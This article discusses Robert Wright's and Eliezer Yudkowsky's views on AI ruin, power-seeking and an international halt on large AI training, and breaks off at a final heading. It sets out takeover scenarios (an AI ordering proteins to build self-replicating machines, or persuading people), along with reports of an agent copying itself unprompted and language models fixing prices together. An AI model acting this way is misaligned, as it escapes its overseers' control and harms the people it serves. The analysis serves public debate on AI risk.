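# Robert Wright and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI ruin and international coordination

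## What Wright and Yudkowsky recorded together, and when

Robert Wright is an American journalist who writes about evolution, religion and foreign policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). Both men spent much of 2023 talking in public about whether AI might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky argued that it would, and that governments should stop its development. On his podcast, Nonzero, Wright asked a series of guests how dangerous AI was and whether rival countries could govern it together.

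No new conversation between the two from 2023 has come to light. On 28 April of that year, Wright (2023), in *Golden Oldie [2010]: AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*, re-released for paying subscribers a conversation that he and Yudkowsky had recorded thirteen years earlier.

Yudkowsky is not among the guests in the eighty episodes that Nonzero listed from 30 March to 9 December 2023. He could still have appeared earlier or later that year, or in a paywalled segment, since the list omits at least some subscriber-only material, including the April re-release. But it would be odd for a podcast host to record a new interview with Yudkowsky in the year of his greatest fame and not advertise it.

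### The two men and their subject

Wright's books include *The Moral Animal*, *Nonzero*, *The Evolution of God* and *Why Buddhism Is True*. In 2005 he and the journalist Mickey Kaus started Bloggingheads.tv, a website where two people argue by webcam on a split screen. Wright's show *Nonzero*, earlier called *The Wright Show*, developed there, and Kaus is still a frequent guest. Wright has since written a book about AI, *The God Test*. He discussed it with Alan Rozenshtein of the legal publication Lawfare on that outlet's podcast, *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), including its claim that the arrival of AI is a turning point in evolution, and a large one even compared with everything else since life began.

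Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. MIRI began as the Singularity Institute. The biography in PIRSA's *Talks by Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists the institute's subjects as artificial general intelligence, self-improving AI and superintelligence.

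Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky fears that somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody has solved alignment.

Yudkowsky also has a large following as a writer on human reasoning. In November 2006, he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias. In March 2009, according to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky used his posts from that blog to start LessWrong, a community blog and forum that became the main meeting place for people who share his worries about AI.

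Yudkowsky was already an experienced Bloggingheads guest by the time of the 2010 conversation, and had debated the computer scientist Jaron Lanier there. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, a catalogue by riceissa, lists a June 2009 post titled "With whom shall I diavlog?" ("diavlog" was the site's word for a two-person video talk) and a September 2009 post titled "Why I'm Staying On Bloggingheads.tv".

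### The 2010 conversation

The title of the re-release names AI, evolution and the singularity. The singularity is the idea that machines smarter than people would design still smarter machines, at a pace people could not follow. Wright's page for the episode has no summary or transcript. Volunteers did transcribe a different Bloggingheads conversation from the same year, in which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci discussed whether a singularity was plausible. MIRI announced that transcript in *New Transcript* (2013). A quotation from Yudkowsky "on Bloggingheads in 2010" may therefore come from either conversation.

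The best evidence about the talk with Wright is what viewers wrote while arguing about it online, together with what each man has published on the same questions. By the viewers' account, Wright asked Yudkowsky good questions about his field, and Yudkowsky complimented him on them. The comments don't include Yudkowsky's replies about AI, so his position in this 2010 recording can't be compared with his 2023 position. Viewers argued about the part towards the end where the two men disagreed over whether evolution has a purpose.

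Wright had been working on that question for years. In Metanexus' *Nonzero*, he summarised his book of the same name. Its first 22 chapters make a materialist case that biological and cultural evolution have a direction. Given enough time, natural selection was almost certain to produce a species capable of culture and about as complex and intelligent as ours. Human societies then grew larger and more complex because people kept finding non-zero-sum situations, in which the parties can all gain or all lose together, and building arrangements to exploit them. None of this requires a god to steer it, and Wright said explicitly that he was not arguing for one. He turned to higher purpose only in the last couple of chapters, where he suggested that natural selection has such creative power that it is fair to ask whether it is itself "a product of design".

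Wright has held this position since. Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) is the best-known popular case that evolution needs no designer. In *Evolution and Higher Purpose* (2016), Wright granted that the book had refuted one argument for divine purpose in living things, but contended that Dawkins had unwittingly provided the basis for another.

Yudkowsky published the opposite view before he and Wright talked on video. His 2007 essay *An Alien God* starts from the observation that nature looks purposeful yet seems to be at war with itself. A designer who wanted foxes to eat would not also make rabbits better at escaping. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each breeding population has its own evolution, and no single Evolution is in charge. Among foxes, genes that build better rabbit catchers leave more copies in the next generation; among rabbits, genes that build better escapers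 do. Both processes are plain cause and effect, and nothing reconciles them.

Yudkowsky seems to have argued in much the same way with Wright. Viewers recalled the claim that the living world does not behave like something pursuing a goal, because its parts are in conflict. Viewers also discussed a second argument, that we know how natural selection works and that its starting conditions contained nothing like an instruction to make intelligent life. One viewer reported that Wright responded by asking how anybody could know that.

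This answer is better than it sounds, because "purpose" has two senses. It can mean that a thing acts purposefully, with some internal representation of the state it is trying to bring about, or that somebody set the thing up for a reason. A thermostat has both kinds in a small way. Suppose an engineer runs a program in which thousands of random antenna designs compete and the best ones breed. None of the competing designs aims at anything, but the engineer wants an antenna. Yudkowsky's example of foxes and rabbits shows that evolution lacks purpose in the first sense, but it has no bearing on the second, which is the sense Wright cares about.

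But Wright needs some reason to think there was an engineer, and asking "how do you know there wasn't?" doesn't provide one. In his book, he argues from the direction of evolution that a process almost bound to produce intelligence looks more like one somebody arranged. One viewer found this argument appealing but thought there was a simpler explanation. Observers can only find themselves in a world that produced observers. If the universe is big enough, some planets will have had the necessary luck, and their inhabitants will look back on their history and see a plan. The viewer also doubted that intelligence was likely. Life on Earth went about four billion years without it, roughly half the time the planet will stay habitable, and its arrival seems to have depended on an asteroid striking at the right moment.

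This objection is more serious for Wright than the one about foxes and rabbits because it challenges his premise. If intelligence was a fluke, there is no direction left to explain. But a single planet's history can't establish how likely intelligence was, which weakens Wright's claim that it was "almost inevitable" as much as his critic's claim that it was a "fluke".

The conversation may not have been a good test of either man's position. One viewer, who was generally comfortable with Yudkowsky's way of thinking, complained that his talk of "optimization processes" had caught Wright off guard. The viewer also said that Yudkowsky did not ask about Wright's specialty in return, so almost none of the historical evidence in Wright's books came up.

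### What each man recorded in 2023

Yudkowsky's 2023 publicity began in February with an appearance on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, and increased at the end of March, when *Time* published his article. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him the next day. The interview, *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), runs just over four hours. Patel directed impatient listeners to the section from 2:35:00 to 3:43:54, where he tested his main reasons for thinking doom unlikely.

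Wright was publishing his own AI episodes over the same weeks, and the table shows the two calendars side by side. Some of his episodes are dated a day apart on the podcast feed and Bloggingheads.tv, in which case the table gives the earlier date.

| Date in 2023 | Yudkowsky | Wright |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Bankless | |
| 29 March | Article in *Time* | |
| 30 March | Lex Fridman's podcast | A conversation with the chatbot ChatGPT, running GPT-4 |
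| 6 April | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | |
| 11 April | | Michal Kosinski, on whether AI models have subjective experience |
| 18 April | | Moderates a debate between Roko Mijic and Alexander Campbell |
| 21 April | | Mickey Kaus, on international governance of AI |
| 28 April | 2010 conversation with Wright, re-released | 2010 conversation with Yudkowsky, re-released |
| Early May | Logan Bartlett's podcast | |
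| 8 May | EconTalk, with the economist Russ Roberts | |
| 16 May | | Timothy B. Lee, on AI anxiety |
| 19 May | | Mickey Kaus, on the Senate's AI hearing |
| 30 May | | Samuel Hammond, on a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety |
| 4 July | | Timothy Nguyen, on how AI works |
| 25 July | | Connor Leahy, on existential risk |
| Late July | Coleman Hughes's podcast, with Scott Aaronson and Gary Marcus | |
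| 5 September | | Timothy B. Lee, on understanding AI |
| 24 November | | Dan Hendrycks, on existential risk |
| 30 November | | Timothy B. Lee, on the upheaval at OpenAI |
| 5 December | | Daron Acemoglu, on techno-optimism |

The re-release was timely, coming a month after the *Time* article and ten days after the Mijic–Campbell debate, which Bloggingheads.tv billed as about "the perils of artificial intelligence". Mijic had contributed to LessWrong in its early years, so Wright's listeners were already hearing from Yudkowsky's circle, if not from Yudkowsky. Wright had come to the subject that spring through chatbots. He discussed GPT-4 with Kaus at the end of March, according to Bloggingheads.tv, and less than two weeks later he asked Kosinski, a computational psychologist, whether such systems have experiences.

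Wright's interview with Leahy, recorded on 11 July 2023, is probably the closest guide to how Wright would have interviewed Yudkowsky that year. Leahy ran the AI safety company Conjecture and was also publicly alarmed about extinction. The running order for *AI and Existential Risk* (Wright, 2023) lists the meaning of "general" in artificial general intelligence at 14:42, Leahy's warning against trusting AI companies at 29:33, and the question of what an aligned AI would look like at 56:03. Leahy is making his own case, so the interview doesn't show how Yudkowsky would have answered.

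Wright and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, talked on 10 October, and the episode came out on 24 November. At 31:08 in *Is AI Evolving into an Existential Threat?* (Wright, 2023), they discuss "the worrisome Darwinian dynamics of AI development", a familiar subject for Wright. Wright also had sceptics on. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, appeared three times. On his first visit, according to Bloggingheads.tv, he explained why he doubted theories in which a superintelligent AI rapidly takes off.

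Wright has continued to discuss Yudkowsky with other people. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Later that month, in *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse*, Wright (2025) discussed the book's picture of an AI takeover with the researcher David Krueger. In another episode, he spent about twelve minutes with Liron Shapira, an activist who calls himself a Yudkowskian, on a topic Wright listed as "Decoding Yudkowsky's key Darwinian metaphor". Wright and Yudkowsky fell out over evolution in 2010, and Yudkowsky also bases one of his main arguments that unaligned AI would kill everyone on it.

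## Yudkowsky's argument that unaligned AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky was not afraid of the chatbots of 2023. When the hosts of Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, asked him that February how worried people should be about ChatGPT, he answered "zero", because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong. His argument is about superintelligence, and what would happen if somebody built one with anything like present methods. The steps are scattered through the conversation, which *Full Transcript* (2023) gives in writing. In order, they are:

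1. AI will keep getting more capable, until it far exceeds people.
2. Training does not reliably instil the goals that an AI's makers intend.
3. Almost any goal gives a highly capable AI a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown.
4. In a conflict, an AI that far exceeds people would beat them.
5. Nobody can correct the first serious failure, because nobody survives it.

The conclusion is AI ruin, in which unaligned superintelligence kills everyone. The argument fails if any of its five steps is false, so it is weaker than it sounds. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, should put the chance of ruin by this route at about one in three. Yudkowsky is much more confident than that, so he must think every step is close to certain.

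The claim about capability assumes that AI will keep improving, but not that it will reach a given level by a particular date. Yudkowsky told Bankless he hoped that language models would stall and that a ten-year slump in AI would follow, but he didn't expect it. He thought investors were spending so much that some of the money would achieve something, and that at some point an AI would be good enough at AI research to write its own successor. When Hoffman asked how close that point was, Yudkowsky replied, "How the heck would I know?" Wright also expects AI to keep improving. In June 2026 he told Shapira, in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, that even the current kind of system can still improve a lot, because it can work out human mental skills from whatever data people feed it.

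### What natural selection shows about training

On Bankless, Yudkowsky gave the example of asking an AI to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. Making the copy would take new technology, so only a powerful AI could do it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build a powerful AI that would make the copy and leave the rest of the world alone. His claim about training therefore doesn't depend on morality being hard to define.

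Yudkowsky argues from natural selection, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. It favoured only the spread of genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Our ancestors didn't know what genes were, but they had drives, such as a liking for sex, sugar and fat, that led to more descendants in the surroundings where they evolved. In modern surroundings, people with the same drives have sex with condoms and eat ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything their ancestors could find. If selection had made us want to spread our genes, Yudkowsky said, the thought of condoms would revolt us and men would compete to donate to sperm banks.

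Gradient descent is the standard way to train AI. A program measures the error in the system's output, slightly adjusts each of the system's internal numbers in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Like natural selection, gradient descent works on results, so an AI that behaves well in training because it has the intended goal gets the same score as one with a different goal that happens to call for the same behaviour. The two AIs start to behave differently only later, when circumstances change.

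The evolution analogy shows that optimising hard for one thing need not produce a mind that wants that thing. But it's a single case, so it can't show how often training goes wrong or how badly. People also haven't abandoned reproduction. There are eight billion of us, and plenty want children for their own sake.

Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection has a narrower information bottleneck than gradient descent, so it favours simple solutions, whereas gradient descent leaves room for complicated ones. He took this as a reason for more pessimism, since a trained AI might end up with thousands of small, odd wants, none of them quite what its engineers intended. His "wild guess" was that an AI trained to predict people might come to like things that resemble people but are easier to predict.

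AI training differs from natural selection in a more hopeful way, because developers supervise it. They choose the training data, look at the results and train again, which is closer to animal breeding. In his 2023 interview with Yudkowsky, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that breeding people for friendliness and intelligence over many generations would produce friendly, intelligent people. Yudkowsky replied that the breeder starts with minds very like his own, many of them already friendly. Patel then argued that language models might also start somewhere near human psychology, since they learn from human writing. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actor. He said it learns to predict everyone on the internet, but being able to play a person is different from being one. He allowed that human text might make a good outcome ten times likelier, but thought the chance would still be almost zero.

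The actor comparison is a good reason not to assume that a language model has human motives, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's view that the chance of acceptable motives is near zero. Patel made the same point when he distinguished being wary from having no hope.

Some evidence comes from existing AI systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible where there were many trees, then caused deforestation in new surroundings. Thorstad thinks failures like these depend heavily on the systems being simple. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours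 to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

The model's answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model can tell what people would want. Biologists use condoms even though they know exactly what natural selection favoured. Finding out whether a model acts on its answers requires testing it in a situation where it can act.

Wright takes the comparison with evolution more literally than Yudkowsky does. In their conversation about *The God Test*, Rozenshtein and Wright discussed Wright's view that training does the work of both evolution and learning. Wright gave the example of image-recognition networks, which developed filters for detecting edges without being told to, much as brains did over millions of years. Wright went through Yudkowsky's version of the analogy in October 2025, in a segment that Shapira (2025) listed as "Natural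 Selection Leads to Maladaptive Behaviors" in *Robert Wright Interrogates the Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Doom Position*. Wright's version could be reassuring or worrying, because if training can rediscover what evolution built, an AI might pick up some human decency from human writing, and some human deviousness as well.

### Whether intelligence brings a desire for power

Wright's oldest doubt is whether an AI would seek power at all. He told Shapira that in the 2010 conversation he had asked Yudkowsky why it would, given that people have a will to power because of their evolutionary history. The question kept coming up on his podcast. *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?* (Wright, 2023) includes about nine minutes with the sceptic Timothy B. Lee on how exactly AI would take over and whether it would "even want to". *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* (Wright, 2025) has a section with Shapira called "Does intelligence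 want power?"

An AI would not need a will to power to seek resources. A chess engine has no inherited taste for capturing pieces, but it captures them because doing so helps it win. Money, computers and continued existence similarly help with nearly any goal, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. On Yudkowsky's account, an AI would not need to hate people to kill them either, because "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". His co-author Nate Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect".

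Wright now largely accepts this. He says that intelligent systems discover subordinate goals while pursuing the goals they already have, and that these subordinate goals may include power and deception. He told Shapira that he was no longer satisfied with his earlier dismissal of Yudkowsky's scenarios, though he remained much less sure than Yudkowsky that they would happen.

Thorstad isn't persuaded that an agent will pursue power just because power would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for ruin requires an even stronger claim, that AIs will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

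Yudkowsky would presumably reply that the bank is safe only because Thorstad has those other values, and that developers can't reliably give them to an AI. This is a fair reply, but it means the claim about power depends on the claim about training, and on training failing badly. As Thorstad points out, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would worry about it.

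Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put power-seeking on a mathematical footing. They defined the power of a situation as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In a slightly simplified form of Thorstad's notation:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being in it. V* is the total reward the agent would collect by acting as well as possible from then on. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite.

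Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. An agent that has shut down has only one option, staying off. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a region with three states and settle in any of them. If four different rewards are assigned at random to the four states, shutdown gets the highest reward a quarter of the time, and the agent does best by avoiding shutdown the other three quarters.

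In an ingenious objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with a "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. With twelve sheep-counting states and the same three alternatives, the agent now does best in Dreamland four times out of five. If the theorem predicts behaviour, simply adding a Dreamland would make most AIs safe. One could reply that a clever AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then counting states was always a poor guide to its behaviour. That is surely the right conclusion. Training doesn't assign rewards at random, so the theorem is little help in predicting which goals real systems will have.

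Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends largely on whether an AI would ever be satisfied. He predicts that everyone dies because he thinks that, for any world with people in it, the AI would prefer another in which their atoms were put to some other use. That follows if the AI always wants more of something and gives no weight to people, but not if it wants only a modest amount or cares about people a little. Wright and David Krueger spent about five minutes in 2025 discussing whether advanced AIs would be "insatiable". Yudkowsky had told Patel that stories in which an AI has a motive to keep people alive and comfortable are contrived. He was right about Patel's example, an AI that keeps humans around as a source of text to predict, but his claim is harder to defend for an AI whose developers have deliberately trained it to be considerate.

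Wright's own Darwinian argument avoids some of these difficulties. In March 2026 he told Shapira, in *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*, that even if power-seeking is not a general tendency, enormous numbers of AI agents will be acting on their own initiative, and a single one that copies itself and aspires to control could end up in charge. Useful mutations are also rare, he said, but evolution still made use of them. Customers may also favour the wrong traits. For example, Wright would choose an AI agent that could bluff to negotiate his book deal, because he wouldn't want it to admit that no other publisher had made an offer.

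This is more plausible than the claim that nearly every superintelligence would seek power. But it makes winning harder for the rogue agent, which would have to defeat every person and AI with an interest in stopping it, including AIs as capable as itself.

### How a takeover would happen

On Bankless, Yudkowsky sketched a takeover in which an AI acts without announcing itself. It emails instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and pays an unwitting person to mix the proteins when they arrive by post. The mixture builds microscopic machines out of diamond-like material, which multiply using sunlight and air. A few days later, everyone on Earth dies in the same second. Yudkowsky said an AI no smarter than himself might think of this plan, and he expected a smarter one to find a better one.

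In a May 2024 conversation republished in *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me* (Shapira, 2025), Wright complained that Yudkowsky treats the subject as a problem in formal logic, when most people want to know how events would unfold. He told Shapira that people who share Shapira's fears should find or write a film or novel that gets plausibly from the present to a world run by AI, because "You can't just jump to the Matrix." Shapira suggested that an AI might take down the internet and manipulate people until enough of them worked for it to make it more powerful than a country. When he later introduced the recording, Shapira admitted that he might not have answered everything to Wright's satisfaction.

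Yudkowsky answers this kind of complaint by saying that nobody can predict a stronger player's winning moves. He can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat him without knowing where it will move. This is a good answer but a limited one, because people know that Stockfish wins from having watched it win, in a game with fixed rules and every piece in view. A superintelligence trying to build new microscopic machines would have to find out how they behave, perhaps through slow experiments in laboratories that people control. The claim that it would win depends on its intelligence making up for such delays before anybody notices and responds.

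Shapira's scenario requires only persuasion, not new physics. Wright told Shapira in 2026 that studies had already found GPT-4 better than the average person at changing people's minds. When Wright raised worries about current agents, Shapira replied that people could still switch off any AI that went rogue. He expects that to change once AIs are more capable, and he compared their eventual advantage to that of a modern army attacking the ancient Greeks.

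Another objection is that no single AI will get far enough ahead. A reader's comment on Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, quotes a forecast that the result will be "a pluralistic and competitive economy" much like the present one. That would help only if the AIs kept one another in check on people's behalf. Wright described to Shapira an experiment in which researchers put two language models in charge of competing companies and told them to maximise profit. The models could communicate, and they began fixing prices without anyone suggesting it. Price-fixing is much less serious than a coup, but the experiment shows that competition between AIs can break down at customers' expense.

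Wright thought extinction was much less likely than Yudkowsky did. He told Shapira that the chance of human extinction within a century was "closer to 5% than 0". Giving each of the five steps in Yudkowsky's argument a 55% chance yields about 5%, so someone could take every step seriously and still think ruin is unlikely. Wright was much gloomier about catastrophes short of extinction. He wished he could put the chance of an unprecedented one within a century below 50%, but wasn't sure he could.

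### The first serious failure

Yudkowsky told Bankless that researchers could solve alignment if they had fifty years and unlimited retries. Scientists usually begin a new field too optimistic, try things that fail, and learn from the failures why the problem is hard. For example, AI's founders hoped in the mid-1950s to make substantial progress with ten researchers in two months, but it took about seventy years to get to ChatGPT. Yudkowsky argued that the first team to get superintelligence badly wrong, however, would kill everybody. Shapira lists this as the "First Try" problem.

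The argument holds only if developers learn too little from earlier failures. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will go wrong first, while people can still switch them off, and developers can study what happened. Yudkowsky answered in the Patel interview that methods that work on present systems will predictably fail as the systems get smarter. A weak AI may also behave well only because it would lose if it resisted, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how an AI that could win would behave. Early failures are therefore less informative than they would be in a field like aviation, but still somewhat useful.

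Wright thinks there is already cause for concern. In March 2026 he retold a story to Shapira about OpenClaw, a program that uses a language model to do tasks for its owner and often acts unprompted. Its creator was travelling with the only copy on his laptop, and told the program he hoped nobody would steal the laptop. By Wright's account, the program then copied some version of itself to the creator's home computer without being asked. It couldn't have copied the underlying language model, but it didn't need to, because it could reach the model from anywhere.

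The story is second-hand, and Wright wasn't sure what the program had copied. It may be a small example of an AI protecting its own existence because that helps with its other goals. But the creator had just said he was worried about losing the program, so it may only have been trying to please him. The story doesn't show which motive a superintelligence would have. Wright was more struck by the customers, some of whom were buying a separate computer for OpenClaw to limit the damage it could do.

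## The proposed halt and Wright's questions about cooperation

In late March 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a short pause was better than none, but he didn't sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In his TIME article of 29 March, he proposed an enforced international halt to training AI systems above a set size.

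### The terms of the halt

The halt would cover every large new training run in the world and would have no end date. Governments and armed forces would get no exemption. Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI that solves only problems in biology, doesn't learn from internet text and never starts talking or planning, but he would drop it if it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky proposed shutting down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that train the most powerful AI. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and would keep lowering the cap because researchers keep finding ways to get more capable systems out of the same computing power. Yudkowsky didn't say where the cap should start or how fast it should fall. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years of AI research so far, which suggests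 a halt of thirty years or more.

To stop the banned training from moving abroad, countries would immediately make agreements and track every GPU sold. Tracking would help them verify that others were keeping the agreements, because building a large cluster takes a great many GPUs.

The last clause covers a country outside the agreement that builds a cluster. Yudkowsky wrote that other countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange.

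### The dispute over force

Some readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some accused him of proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied in two addenda. On 30 March he wrote that all laws and treaties ultimately depend on force, and that he had been frank about what the halt would require so that honest opponents could argue it was too much. He distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful force. For example, he thinks some local planning laws are wrong, but he doesn't endorse shooting the councillor who enforces them.

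The next day he said he had meant that a coalition should destroy the data centre by conventional means, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in reply. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

The article supports his clarification. But the clarification is only about who would use nuclear weapons first. Bombing a nuclear power is dangerous either way, so anyone who objected to the article because it might lead to nuclear war still has the same reason to object.

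Yudkowsky defended making the threat explicit, arguing that a vague one is more dangerous. He reasoned that if Britain, the United States and China believed a large Russian cluster could kill everyone, they would bomb it even if they were sure Russia would retaliate. If Russia's leaders didn't know this, they might build the cluster, expecting the others to back down. He thought the three countries should announce their intentions even if they were wrong about the AI, because their belief would be enough to start a war.

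Other critics pointed out that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. That attack is a precedent for the airstrike, but it didn't carry the risk of nuclear retaliation that had alarmed people, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

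In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an EA Forum discussion of the article, one commenter noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Another thought that a call for pre-emptive strikes, including against nuclear powers, should make people take seriously the case against "naive utilitarianism", which means following a calculation of consequences into crazy-sounding actions. That objection seems right for most governments, which don't share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of ruin, but for somebody who does share it, the strike is clearly justified.

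### Why he published it anyway

Patel began his interview with Yudkowsky by asking what the article was for, given that governments probably wouldn't adopt such a treaty. Yudkowsky agreed that they probably wouldn't. He had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were quite open to it. After that, it seemed foolish and undignified to him not even to try saying what ought to be done. He said he had no cleverer purpose.

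Patel worried that a halt in 2023 would look like a false alarm, since the AI of the time wasn't dangerous, and suggested saving public support for a halt until GPT-6. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was calling present systems dangerous. He thought GPT-5 would probably not end the world either, but that by the time it arrived people would have built its predecessors into everything, and stopping would be harder. He added that algorithms would keep improving under any cap on compute, so a higher starting cap would leave less time before AI became dangerous.

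This last point is a good reason to start early, but it also means the halt only delays the danger unless the cap falls as fast as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to solve alignment in a few years. He hoped people would use the delay to make themselves more intelligent, which is why he had considered an exception for biology. He called this a "Hail Mary", the American football term for a desperate long pass. In his addendum of 31 March he wrote that he expected everybody to die, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could still decide otherwise, even if Russia refused to join.

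### Wright and the second cold war

That spring, Wright was asking whether rival governments could govern AI together. On 21 April 2023 he and Kaus discussed the case for international governance and, in the words of Bloggingheads.tv, why "Cold War II makes that harder". "Cold War II" refers to the growing hostility between the United States and its rivals, especially China. Four days later Wright's listeners heard another view of China from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who thought it was a threat worth containing.

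Wright published his own answer in *The Washington Post* in June. In the version in his newsletter, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023), he called for a change in foreign policy as great as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union. This time, he argued, the United States should move closer to its adversary, China, and draw it into an international effort to guide AI.

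Wright's case didn't depend on AI causing extinction. In *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (Wright, 2023), a summary of the same article, he predicted waves of unemployment, more online tribal conflict and better tools for hackers. Regulating AI would take intrusive monitoring and frequent changes to the rules, and he thought governments would find both much harder to accept in a cold war.

A government can agree with all this without believing in AI ruin, which makes Wright's case easier to accept than Yudkowsky's. But it's a weaker reason to let a rival's inspectors into a data centre, because a country can deal with much of its unemployment at home. Wright gave better examples in 2026, when he told Rozenshtein and his own audience on *Scaling Laws* that AI might help somebody make a bioweapon, or that a hacking program might spread from one data centre to another, and national policy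 alone can't keep either out.

In *AI enlightenment is dawning* (NonZero Newsletter, August 2023), Wright praised a *Foreign Affairs* article by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, but complained that it wasn't radical enough. Bremmer and Suleyman hoped that the United States and China could cooperate on AI while staying adversaries elsewhere, whereas Wright wanted a broad détente. He argued that if AI was as dangerous as they said, both countries should give lower priority to the disputes that stood in the way.

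This is in some tension with Wright's June article, which quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton citing the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for cooperation. Those countries made their agreements during the Cold War. Wright's 2026 answer is that tense rivals can make a few deals but AI will require more than a few, and that nuclear weapons are easier to monitor than AI.

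In October 2023, Wright asked Hendrycks whether safe AI is possible without international cooperation, and they discussed it for about six minutes, according to Wright's running order. They returned to the subject in 2025, and by then Wright clearly disagreed with Hendrycks about threats.

### Seeing the other side

Wright sets out his view most fully in his book *The God Test* (Wright, 2026). The title refers mainly to the sort of test a god might set, in which people can save themselves only by behaving better. Reviewing the book for UnHerd, Scialabba (2026) connected it to Wright's argument in *Nonzero* that evolution favours cooperation. Wright's reasoning is again non-zero-sum, in that an AI catastrophe would hurt both the United States and China, so both gain by preventing it.

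Two sides can have a common interest without both noticing it. Wright therefore stresses cognitive empathy, understanding how somebody else sees a situation without necessarily sympathising or agreeing. His usual example is American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Washington regards them as defensive, but he told Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* (2026) that many people in China think the aim is simply to keep China down. An American official who thinks this is nonsense still needs to know that people believe it, because the belief affects how China will react.

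Wright thinks a mental habit called attribution error makes this difficult. He told the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith in *The God Test*, a podcast interview named after the book, that people blame a friend's bad behaviour on circumstances and an enemy's on character. When an enemy does something good, they dismiss it as a pose. A government that thinks this way can't learn much from a rival's offer to halt.

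Wright also wants what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge that countries pick up about each other through trade, travel and science. If Chinese and American researchers have drinks together after a conference, each country will know more about what the other's laboratories are doing. He sees this as an addition to formal monitoring. During the Cold War, he said, Americans were fairly sure that France wasn't plotting against them, partly because the two countries had so much contact.

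Yudkowsky's halt may need less of the close knowledge Wright has in mind than Wright's broader plans do. Wright told Goldsmith that a pause in training major new models is "probably the easiest verification case you can imagine", since a huge training cluster is hard to hide. But Yudkowsky's cap would keep falling, and smaller clusters are easier to hide, so after enough years a halt would need that knowledge too.

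Goldsmith doubted that any of this could happen in time. He said international cooperation takes decades to build and nationalism was growing. The Western allies had also had an American military guarantee to hold them together. Wright didn't claim to be optimistic, but he hoped fear of AI would make countries feel they were in a common endeavour, perhaps after a near miss rather than a catastrophe. Goldsmith said the book had left him more pessimistic than before.

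### The case against racing China

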